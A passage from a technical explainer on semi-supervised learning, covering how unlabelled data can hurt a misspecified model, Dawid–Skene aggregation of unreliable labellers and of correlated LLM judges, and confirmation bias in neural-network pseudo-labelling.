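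A few gold labels can supply such a start. In d coordinates with variance 1, a single example lies about √d from the centre of its class. Suppose there are 100 coordinates and the class centres are ten apart. The guarantee then covers starting errors of up to five. One labelled example per class gives an error of about ten, while averaging five per class reduces it to about 4.5. A worse start might also succeed, because most of a random error in 100 dimensions is perpendicular to the line between the class centres and brings the estimate no closer to the other class.

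### Why a wrong model gets worse with more data

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) show in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* that when the model is wrong, unlabelled data can raise a classifier's error even where more labelled data would lower it. Researchers had seen such results before, and several blamed numerical trouble in EM. Numerical trouble cannot be the full explanation, because the paper's theorem concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood, however one finds it.

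Let C be the class of an example and X its inputs. Let λ now stand for the labelled share, meaning the probability that the label of any given example is available. The labelled examples must be a random sample of all the examples. With unlimited data, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the θ that maximises

λ · E[log p(C, X|θ)] + (1 − λ) · E[log p(X|θ)],

where E is the average over the true distribution.

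The proof is short. A labelled example contributes log p(C, X|θ) to the log-likelihood and an unlabelled one contributes log p(X|θ), apart from constants that do not involve θ. Since a share λ of the examples is labelled and the rest are unlabelled, the average contribution converges to the expression above by the law of large numbers. Under standard regularity conditions, the maximiser of the average then converges to the maximiser of the limit.

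Since log p(C, X|θ) equals log p(X|θ) + log p(C|X, θ), the same objective can be written as

E[log p(X|θ)] + λ · E[log p(C|X, θ)].

The first term measures how well the model describes the inputs, and its weight is the same whatever the labelled share. The second measures how well the model predicts classes, and it is multiplied by λ. With a thousand labelled e-mails and a million unlabelled ones, λ is about 0.001. Class prediction then has almost no influence on the parameters, except where the first term does not determine them.

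Suppose first that the model is correct, so that some θ* reproduces the true distribution. Then θ* maximises both terms, because the loss from using any other distribution is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Every λ therefore gives the same answer, and the estimate has no bias in the limit. More unlabelled data only reduce its variance, because they add information about the parameters. This is why theory from the 1970s onwards was favourable to unlabelled data. The result holds for large samples and the global maximum, so EM can still lose accuracy from a bad starting point, even with a correct model.

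When the model is wrong, the two terms usually have different peaks. Let θ_L be the solution from labelled data alone (λ = 1) and θ_U the solution from unlabelled data alone (λ = 0), assuming someone names the classes. As the labelled share falls, the estimate moves continuously from θ_L to θ_U. If θ_U classifies worse, a developer who starts with a large labelled set and keeps adding unlabelled data will eventually see the error rise towards that of θ_U.

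Labelled data have no such effect. Adding more of them brings the estimate closer to θ_L, which stays fixed, though it may not be the best classifier the model can represent. Bias usually depends only on the model and the true distribution, so it is rather surprising that here it also depends on the mix of labelled and unlabelled data.

### An example with a false independence assumption

In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, an earlier draft of the same paper, Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo work through a case in which the model has a single error. Each example has two measurements, x and y. Class A makes up 60% of the examples and is centred at x = 0, y = 1.5. Class B makes up the other 40% and is centred at x = 1.5, y = 0. Every variance is 1. The measurements are independent within class A but have a correlation of 0.8 within class B.

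The analyst knows the centres and the variances, and has to estimate only the share of class A, η. She uses naive Bayes, which assumes that x and y are independent within both classes. Her classifier then assigns an example to A whenever

y − x > (2/3) · log((1 − η)/η).

With labelled data, counting the examples in A soon gives 0.6. With unlabelled data, EM averages the responsibilities of class A, and the false assumption of independence distorts them. If independence held, the examples from B would have an average responsibility of 0.25 for A when η is 0.6, which would exactly offset what the examples from A lose to B. But the correlation in class B gives y − x a variance of only 0.4, compared with 2 under the model. Fewer of B's examples therefore fall near A, and their average responsibility for A is only 0.17. This brings the average over all examples to 0.57, which becomes the new η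 in the M-step. The smaller η lowers the responsibilities again, and η eventually settles at 0.545.

The next table adds two intermediate mixes, which follow from the theorem.

| Labelled share of the data | Estimated share of class A | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.600 | 7.4% |
| 50% | 0.580 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 0.554 | 8.0% |
| Almost none | 0.545 | 8.1% |

The best boundary of this form has an error of 7.0% and corresponds to an estimate of η of about 0.67. The true share is 0.6, so overestimating η would partly make up for the wrong assumption about correlation. Here, unlabelled data push the estimate in the other direction. With a different correlation and different class sizes, they could push it the right way even though the model is wrong, and Cozman and colleagues note that such cases are easy to construct.

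### When the gain outweighs the harm

The table assumes unlimited data. With few labels, the count of class A is noisy, and unlabelled data may help despite the bias. In the example, ten labels alone give an average error of 9.6%, and adding unlimited unlabelled data lowers it to 8.1%. A hundred labels alone give about 7.5%, so adding the unlabelled data makes that classifier worse.

Cozman and colleagues found this pattern in real records. They used the Adult database of census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained naive Bayes on 30, 300 and 3,000 labelled records and added growing numbers of unlabelled ones. With 30 labelled records, the unlabelled ones reduced the error, but as the labelled set grew, adding them increased it. The same happened with Nigam and colleagues' web pages.

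This may also explain why the best results for unlabelled data came from text. Nigam and colleagues' models had to estimate thousands of word probabilities, and estimates from the few labelled documents alone were very noisy. Cozman and colleagues consider it more plausible that the drop in variance outweighed the added bias than that naive Bayes is a correct model of text. They report that problems with many features and modest labelled sets consistently tend to benefit from unlabelled data. Nigam and colleagues had suggested that extra features could worsen the harm, but by the variance argument, they should reduce it. Both effects can occur, since a new feature can add both variance for the unlabelled data to reduce and another false independence assumption.

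The value of a label compared with an unlabelled example depends on what the developer still needs to learn. If the model is correct and unlabelled data have already fixed the regions, labels are needed only to name them. If an example falls in its own class's region 90% of the time, a single label names a region wrongly 10% of the time, the majority of three labels 2.8%, and the majority of five 0.9%. Castelli and Cover proved that this error falls exponentially with the number of labels. For locating the class centres, an unlabelled example is worth a fixed fraction of a labelled one, between 0.11 and 0.98 in the earlier table. Both calculations assume a correct model. If the model is wrong, the regions may be in the wrong place, and using a few labels to name them cannot correct their position.

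### What the remedies can do

Down-weighting the unlabelled data, as Nigam and colleagues did, means choosing a larger λ than the data supply, so it can only select a point on the path between θ_U and θ_L. If the best classifier lies along that path, a well-chosen weight gives a better classifier than either end. In the example with correlated measurements, the best boundary lies beyond the labelled end, so the best weight for the unlabelled data is zero. Cozman and colleagues found such a case with the Shuttle data set. With 100 labelled and 43,400 unlabelled examples, the error of naive Bayes rose steadily as weight moved from the labelled to the unlabelled data.

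A richer model deals with the cause. If the analyst estimated the correlation in class B along with η, her model would include the true distribution, and unlabelled data would help her. On Shuttle, Cozman and colleagues first let each feature depend on one other feature as well as on the class, which lowered the error considerably. Searching over more general networks of dependencies lowered it much further but took a huge amount of computation. Sometimes they did better by removing a feature, which can also remove a false assumption from the model. But a richer model has more parameters to estimate and often more local maxima, and nobody can be sure that it is rich enough.

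*Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fox-Roberts and Rosten, 2014) derives upper and lower bounds on the bias that unlabelled data introduce. Such bounds help in deciding how far to trust a semi-supervised fit. They do not show whether the classifier gets better or worse, because a biased estimate can classify better than an unbiased one, as an η of 0.67 would in the example.

A developer could also switch to a model of p(C|X) alone, such as logistic regression. Ordinary maximum likelihood for these models ignores unlabelled inputs, so the inputs can neither harm nor improve the classifier. Cozman and colleagues conjecture that any method that benefits from unlabelled data when its assumptions hold may be harmed by such data when those assumptions fail. They offer no proof, but they cite published results that seem to fit the conjecture. These results concern co-training, in which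 two classifiers label data for each other.

Cozman and colleagues also suggest treating a loss of accuracy as a warning. If a classifier does significantly worse on held-out labelled data after unlabelled data are added to its training set, the model is probably wrong and needs changing. The drop could instead come from a bad local maximum, so it makes sense to restart EM from the parameters fitted to the labelled data alone before rebuilding the model. Where labels can be bought, they think a few hundred well-chosen ones may be more useful than thousands of unlabelled examples.

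## Inferring true labels from several unreliable labellers

Labels from people are often wrong, and two people may label the same item differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in patient records, where any recorded answer may be wrong and nobody knows the true one. They treated the true answer as a latent variable and used EM to estimate each observer's error rates. The method can do much better than a majority vote, but it assumes that labellers make mistakes independently.

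### The model and its two steps

Suppose the network administrator asks several colleagues to sort her archive. The Dawid–Skene model makes three assumptions.

1. Every e-mail has one true label, and a share πₖ of the archive belongs to class k.
2. Each colleague j has a confusion matrix θⱼ, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the truth is k.
3. Once the true label is fixed, one colleague's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

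A labeller's confusion matrix contains more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a cautious colleague marks 95% of urgent messages as urgent, but also 30% of ordinary ones. Her "ordinary" label is much stronger evidence than her "urgent" label, because it divides the odds of urgency by 0.70/0.05, or 14, while "urgent" multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.

The E-step calculates the responsibility of class k for item i from the labels lᵢⱼ that the item received:

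rᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ · θ₁(k, lᵢ₁) · θ₂(k, lᵢ₂) · … · θⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ),

with one factor per labeller, scaled so that the responsibilities for an item add up to 1. The M-step counts answers, with the responsibilities as fractional labels:

πₖ = average of rᵢ(k) over all items

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of rᵢ(k) over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of rᵢ(k) over all the items that j labelled).

Estimation usually starts by setting rᵢ(k) to the share of labellers who chose k for item i, or by giving the majority's choice a responsibility of 1. The assumption that each item has one true label suits disagreements caused by mistakes better than those caused by differences in taste, so labels from groups who want different things need another model.

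### One good labeller against two weak ones

Suppose Ana sorts 90% of e-mails correctly, while Ben and Carl each manage 60%. Half the archive is urgent, and each person is equally accurate on both classes. On one message Ana votes yes (urgent) and the other two vote no. The odds for yes are

(0.9/0.1) · (0.4/0.6) · (0.4/0.6) = 9 · (2/3)² = 4,

so the probability that the message is urgent is 0.8, and Ana's vote overrules the majority. On a log scale her vote weighs 2.20 and each of the others weighs 0.41. Five colleagues like Ben could not outvote her, but six could.

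The administrator doesn't know these accuracies, but she can work them out from how often the three agree. Let a be twice a person's accuracy minus 1, which is 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben and Carl. If two people err independently, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their a values. Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of messages, which gives products of 0.16. Ben and Carl agree on 52%, which gives 0.04. For Ana,

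a² = 0.16 · 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,

so a is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Nobody has looked at a gold label.

EM reaches the same answer gradually, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". Starting from majority vote with unlimited mail, EM estimates Ana's accuracy at 82% and the others' at 76% in the first round. By the sixth round, her vote outweighs theirs combined, and EM has already changed most of the labels it will eventually change. The accuracy estimates take far longer to settle, and near the solution, halving their remaining error takes about 200 rounds.

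### What identifies the accuracies

With two classes, three labellers can produce eight vote patterns, which give seven independent frequencies. The model has seven unknowns, namely two error rates per labeller and the share of urgent mail. Two labellers give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so their votes alone cannot determine the unknowns. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) gives explicit formulas for three medical tests, where the tests are the labellers and the true label is whether the patient has the disease. For more classes, *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) builds on a theorem by Kruskal about three observed variables.

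As with unlabelled clusters, the administrator cannot tell from the votes alone which class is which, so a² = 0.64 also has the solution a = −0.8, in which all three colleagues are usually wrong. To exclude this solution, she has to assume that her colleagues are better than chance on average. Starting EM from the majority vote normally leads it to the solution that fits this assumption.

The assumption can hold even when most labellers are poor. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most labellers are spammers whose answers carry no information. In that case, majority voting does not converge to the true labels, but the error of the Dawid–Skene estimator falls exponentially. The likelihood can have several peaks, so in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) compute a first estimate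 with a spectral method based on matrix decomposition, then refine it with EM. They prove that this combination achieves the best possible convergence rate up to a logarithmic factor.

Measuring agreement between weak labellers precisely also takes many items. Ben and Carl agree only two percentage points more often than chance, and with 1,000 e-mails the standard error of that excess is 1.6 points. Estimating Ana's accuracy involves dividing by this excess.

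### When two labellers share their mistakes

Now suppose Ben and Carl learned the job from the same outdated guide. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they tend to be wrong about the same messages. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they agree on 76% of messages instead of 52%. Ana's agreement with each of them stays at 58%. The same calculation now gives an estimated accuracy of 61% for Ana and 86% for each of the other two.

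The next table gives the accuracies that maximise the likelihood at several error correlations, still with unlimited mail.

| Correlation between Ben's and Carl's errors | Estimated accuracy of Ana | Estimated accuracy of Ben and Carl | Share of inferred labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 65% | 78% |
| 0.125 | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 86% | 70% |
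| 1 | 58% | 100% | 60% |

A correlation of 0.05 is enough for Ben and Carl to outvote Ana. At or above that level, the method produces the same labels as a majority vote, but with unwarranted confidence. At a correlation of 0.5, when Ben and Carl both disagree with Ana, it gives their answer a 96% probability, but they are right in only 16% of those cases. Starting from a majority vote, EM reaches the wrong estimates of 61% and 86% in four rounds, whereas it took hundreds to reach the correct answer in the independent case.

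The wrong accuracies reproduce the frequency of every vote pattern exactly, so more mail or better starting points cannot help, and checking how well the model fits the votes would not reveal the error. The votes are equally consistent with Ben and Carl being good and independent or being poor and sharing mistakes.

The same problem arises in medical testing. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* states that general positive correlation among tests would make its model overestimate their accuracy. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that error estimates depend on the dependence assumed between tests, and that it is nearly impossible to tell competing assumptions apart.

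A fourth labeller can help. Suppose Dora is right 70% of the time and never saw the guide. She agrees with Ana on 66% of messages and with Ben on only 54%, which is inconsistent with Ben being the better labeller. Applying the earlier formula to Ana, Ben and Dora again gives Ana an accuracy of 90%. According to the p53 paper, an analyst with more than three tests can add correlation terms and see whether the fit improves. If Dora had learned from the guide too, her votes would support Ben and Carl instead.

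The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that falsely assuming independence biased the estimates, but it reiterates earlier findings that treating one imperfect test as the gold standard is much worse. Relying on Ana alone would be an exception because she is so much better than the other labellers, but the administrator can't tell that from three sets of votes.

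### Panels of language-model judges

Developers now often replace human labellers with LLM judges, language models that they prompt to grade an output or choose between two. Several judges should in principle cancel out each other's quirks. (Votes among repeated samples from a single model raise separate problems, which a later section covers.)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on four tasks of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two responses.

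| Task | Mean error correlation | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene made almost no difference on two tasks, helped slightly on one and made results worse on MNLI. Picking the best judge would have worked better on three of the four tasks, but identifying that judge requires gold labels. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

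A standard formula converts the average error correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For MNLI, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. Adding more similar judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.6 here. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but this estimate is rougher because it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

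Some of the shared "errors" on the language tasks may be defensible, because the gold label was the most common answer among 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The judges' errors were also highly correlated on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

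Better models can make more correlated mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had an error correlation of 0.56. Each was 91–93% accurate on RewardBench pairs, and their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found a similar pattern across many more models, where pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

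Language models often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges assessed 84 items that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so.

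*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other work, so different questions may explain some of the gap.

Dawid–Skene does better in *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), where five judges rated summaries, dialogue responses and translations. On 1,600 summaries, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.555, where 1 means identical order, compared with 0.521 for the judges' plain average. On random subsets of 50 summaries, Dawid–Skene scored 0.529 and the average scored 0.526. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene needs a 25-cell confusion matrix for each judge, and 50 items leave most of those cells nearly empty. Ahn's alternative, also called AGORA, gives each judge one sensitivity and four thresholds on a common quality scale,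 and it scored 0.550 on the same subsets. It needs less data, but it still treats the judges' errors as independent once an item's quality is known.

### Putting the dependence into the model

The same problem arises in weak supervision, where the labellers are short rules called labelling functions. One rule might mark an e-mail as urgent if it contains "server" and abstain otherwise. A label model combines the rules' votes into probabilistic labels, which are then used to train an ordinary classifier. According to *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), two popular systems, Snorkel and FlyingSquid, use a model equivalent to Dawid–Skene and add correlations between pairs of rules. Without these correlations, the model would treat two rules that look for nearly the same words as independent evidence. Snorkel infers which rules depend on each other, while FlyingSquid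 requires the user to specify the dependencies.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use an Ising model to account for correlations between language-model judges. The model scores each pattern of yes and no votes by adding a number for every judge that votes yes and another for every pair that both vote yes. The probability of a pattern is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the pair numbers are the same for both classes, they cancel out of the odds, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that allow for the correlations. If they differ between classes, agreement within a pair is itself evidence about the label.

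Even with correct error rates, a method can infer the wrong label if it wrongly assumes that the judges are independent. In one example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote together and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judge 1 votes no while judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A method that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97%. The correct figure is 4%, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no as when it is yes.

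They then tested six LLM judges on three tasks and fitted every aggregation model without gold labels. On judging whether a passage answers a question, a plain majority vote was 80% accurate, a vote with EM weights 82%, and the Ising model with class-specific pairs 90%. On toxic comments the figures were 69%, 72% and 79%, and on spotting incorrect summaries 60%, 61% and 68%.

These gains are some evidence against Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation cannot overcome correlated judges. Kohli tried one method that uses correlations, which closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI. That method only reweights the votes, so it cannot use agreement within a pair as evidence. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, and the main comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues leaves out the best single judge.

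*CARE* (2026) instead models hidden influences shared by all the judges, such as a bias toward longer answers. In Ahn's comparison on the full data sets, it beat the plain average but scored slightly below Dawid–Skene.

Each dependence term adds another unknown to estimate. With six judges, the class-specific Ising model has 43 unknowns and the vote patterns supply 63 independent numbers, but with four judges it has 21 unknowns and only 15 numbers. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) faced this shortage with medical tests and had to develop an iterative algorithm that limits the number of parameters, described in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. For Ana, Ben and Carl, adding even one correlation term would give the model more unknowns than their votes could determine.

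### What a few gold labels add

The NIH page describes a follow-up by Albert and Dodd in which a small percentage of patients also had a gold-standard test. This made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence between the other tests. But the benefit depends on how the analyst uses the gold-standard results.

The simplest way to use gold labels is to fix the responsibilities of the gold items and run Dawid–Skene on everything. In the example with an error correlation of 0.5, under the weighted objective of Cozman and colleagues, the likelihood is higher at the wrong accuracies than at the true ones until about one message in six has a gold label, or roughly 1,700 in an archive of 10,000. If the administrator instead used 100 gold labels only to score her colleagues, she would estimate Ana's accuracy at about 90% and the others' at about 60%, with standard errors of three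 and five percentage points.

Using gold labels only to start EM offers less protection. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language-model classifiers this way, using 400 human annotations to set the initial confusion matrices. Two labellers' votes alone cannot identify the model's parameters, so the estimates must depend heavily on those initial matrices and on the study's built-in preference for accurate labellers.

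Adding a few gold labels can make the results worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fitted a related model to repeated LLM judgements and measured how often it ranked a true case above a false one. Where the judgements barely separated the two classes, the model scored 0.650 without gold labels, 0.517 (close to chance) with gold labels for 5% of items, and 0.648 with gold labels for half. The version with gold labels did not require the judge to be better than chance, so with few labels it sometimes reversed the two classes. Keeping that requirement should prevent the reversal.

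Hossain and colleagues use around 100 trusted examples to choose among a majority vote, a stricter majority and two rules that discount shared errors. On eight data sets about factual accuracy, their selector chose the plain majority every time, so the other three rules brought no gain there. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a fixed number of gold labels is usually more useful for calibrating the whole panel, so that its probabilities match observed frequencies, than for dropping the least accurate judges.

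Calibration has to account for which labeller gave which answer. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which combines four readers of administrative text, three of them language models, tries a simple method that passes the Dawid–Skene probability through a rising curve fitted to reference labels. No rising curve could calibrate the administrator's labels, because the model assigns 96% probability to an answer that is right 16% of the time when Ben and Carl outvote Ana, but only 61% to one that is right 90% of the time when they split and her vote decides. The paper also fits a regression that takes each reader's answer as an input. With enough gold labels, such a regression could learn to give Ana's answers more weight.

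## Pseudo-labels in neural networks and how their errors persist

A neural network that learns from its own predictions has no independent labels to reveal its mistakes, unlike a set of e-mails labelled by several people, where a mistake can show up as a disagreement. Once the network has learned a wrong pseudo-label, its next prediction for that example will usually repeat the mistake with more confidence. Researchers have found several ways to limit this problem, and by 2020 an image classifier could reach almost 90% accuracy on a standard benchmark from four labels per class. But these methods work best on uncertain or scattered errors, and a network can still misclassify a whole group of similar examples with high confidence.

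### The algorithm and its training signal

The usual procedure is self-training with a filter. The network first trains on the gold labels alone. In each later round, it trains on the gold labels and only those pseudo-labels whose probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between target and prediction. If q(y) is the target probability of class y and p(y) is the network's prediction, the loss for one example is

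−Σ q(y) · log p(y).

The network computes p from one score per class, called a logit, and a higher logit gives a higher probability. Gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss. For each class, it pushes the logit in proportion to

q(y) − p(y).

If the network's own probabilities serve unchanged as the targets, q equals p and every push is zero. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) shows that the current parameters already minimise this loss, so training may never change them. Drawing a hard label at random from the predicted probabilities does not help on average. An e-mail with a 0.6 probability of being urgent gets the label "urgent" 60% of the time, with a push of +0.4, and "ordinary" 40% of the time, with a push of −0.6, so the average push is still zero.

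EM can learn from soft guesses because its model also describes the inputs. A classifier that models only p(y|x) needs an added principle to connect the inputs to the classes, as Oliveira, Cozman and Cohen (2005) note in *Splitting the Unsupervised and Supervised Components of Semi-Supervised Learning*.

The training signal must therefore come from a difference between the target and the prediction. Developers can create this difference by hardening the target, by using different versions of the input to compute the target and the prediction, or by taking the target from a different teacher. A threshold controls which examples contribute, but it cannot create a signal alone, because when the target is the model's own unchanged probability, the gradient is zero whether or not the example passes.

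Hardening turns the 0.6 into a target of 1, as hard EM does. The push is now +0.4, whether or not the e-mail is urgent. In a two-class network with a single logit, one step of that size raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.69, and ten steps, each equal to the push at that point, raise it to 0.91. If the original 0.6 was well calibrated, the increase is in the wrong direction for four in ten such e-mails. The push shrinks as the prediction approaches its target. Once the network has fully learned a wrong pseudo-label, that label adds almost nothing to the loss, so minimizing the loss does not correct it.

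Kumar and colleagues point out that if nothing limits the size of its weights, a linear classifier can fit its own hard labels perfectly by multiplying all its weights by a large number. This raises its confidence but leaves every prediction unchanged. Self-training can therefore improve the classifier only if something restricts this scaling, such as a limit on the weights.

### Confirmation bias

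Researchers call overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave a 13-layer network 500 or 4,000 gold labels and treated the other training images as unlabelled. After ten passes over the labelled images, they used the network's probabilities for the unlabelled images as soft targets, which they updated after every later pass until training ended at 400 passes. One extra loss term discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class. Another rewarded confident predictions, because the network's own probabilities provide no training signal when used unchanged as targets.

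The table gives the error on 5,000 held-out images.

| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images in each batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labelling got more than half of the held-out images wrong. A network trained on the 500 gold labels alone had a test error of 43.6%. The comparison is rough, because that network was tested on different images and trained with extra augmentation, but the pseudo-labels may well have done net harm. Arazo and colleagues also found that the pseudo-labelled network's confidence on the images it got wrong rose sharply during training.

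Both remedies in the table weaken the influence of the pseudo-labels. The network learned from batches of 100 images, so with 500 labels a batch contained one gold label on average. Requiring 16 per batch repeats the gold labels more often. Mixup discourages extreme confidence by blending two images and their labels, for instance 70% of a cat with 30% of a dog.

The combination was less reliable on other networks. With 500 labels, a wide residual network still had an error of 29.5%, because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the gold labels. Randomly switching off a tenth of its units during training (dropout) and varying the colours of the images reduced the error to 10.9%. On a third network, the same two additions raised the error from 13.9% to 15.0%.

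Early mistakes seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that additional pseudo-labels helped more early in training, when the network's own pseudo-labels contain the most errors.

### What each remedy corrects

A confidence threshold removes pseudo-labels that the network is unsure about. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) varied the threshold on CIFAR-10 with 250 gold labels and measured the pseudo-labels at the end of training.

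| Threshold | Pseudo-labels kept | Wrong among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

A higher confidence threshold also delays the use of difficult images, because few predictions pass it early in training and more do as the network improves. But even at a threshold of 0.95, about 1,700 wrong labels would pass in a set of 50,000 images. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removed almost half of these errors but did not lower the test error, partly because the network then learned from fewer images.

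FixMatch combines the threshold with augmentation, random changes to an image that should not affect its class. The network predicts a class from a slightly altered copy, which FixMatch flips at random or shifts by up to an eighth of the image's width or height. If the network's confidence reaches the threshold, that class becomes the target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Training on the distorted copy corrects predictions that depend on incidental details, such as a patch of background that the distortion might blank out.

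With 40 gold labels, FixMatch had an error of 11.4%, compared with 64.5% for training on the labels alone. With 250 labels, its error was 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for an older pseudo-labelling method without strong distortion. Sohn and colleagues also trained a version that weakly altered both copies. Its accuracy peaked at 45%, then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they strongly distorted both copies, training broke down early, presumably because the distorted images gave poor targets.

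Comparing a network's predictions on distorted copies of an image cannot reveal a mistake that it makes on every copy. A network that mistakes small aeroplanes against the sky for birds may well do the same with flipped and recoloured versions. The gold labels therefore still matter a great deal. With one label per class, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when the labelled images were highly typical of their classes, but 10% when they were outliers. Sohn and colleagues identified the typical images using models trained on all the labels, which a practitioner with few labels could not do.

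Random fluctuations in the network are another source of bad targets, since its weights change at every step and its predictions change with them. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, take the targets from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's:

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · current student.

With α at 0.999, a sudden change in the student moves the teacher by only a thousandth as much. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 early in training so that the student's first, inaccurate weights would quickly drop out of the average. On photographs of house numbers with 250 gold labels, Mean Teacher had an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 9.7% for a similar method in which the network was its own teacher and 27.8% for training on the labels alone. Averaging smooths out temporary mistakes, but the teacher still makes any mistake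 that every recent version of the student makes. Mean Teacher performed poorly when it used neither augmentation nor dropout.

Adding noise to the student stops it from simply copying the teacher. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) train a teacher on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which number about 1.2 million. The teacher then labels 300 million more images, all undistorted. A student at least as large as the teacher learns to reproduce those labels from distorted images, while training randomly disables parts of its network. The student then becomes the next teacher. Three such rounds produced the best model.

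That model reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier network of the same family. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of the gain to the larger network and 2.9 to the training method. On a set of especially difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. The training started with a good teacher and plenty of gold labels. In the team's early experiments on ImageNet, networks that labelled images for themselves from the start did less well because their first predictions were so poor.

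Xie and colleagues found that soft targets worked as well as hard ones, and Arazo and colleagues found that soft targets worked better. Both results are consistent with the zero-gradient argument, because both methods made the target differ from the prediction in other ways.

Class balancing deals with predictions that pile up in a few classes. One version, distribution alignment, multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share of the gold labels, divides by its average share of recent predictions, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half of the administrator's labelled messages are urgent, but the network has lately given "urgent" an average probability of 80%. A new prediction of 0.6 for "urgent" becomes

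(0.6 · 0.5/0.8) / (0.6 · 0.5/0.8 + 0.4 · 0.5/0.2) = 0.27,

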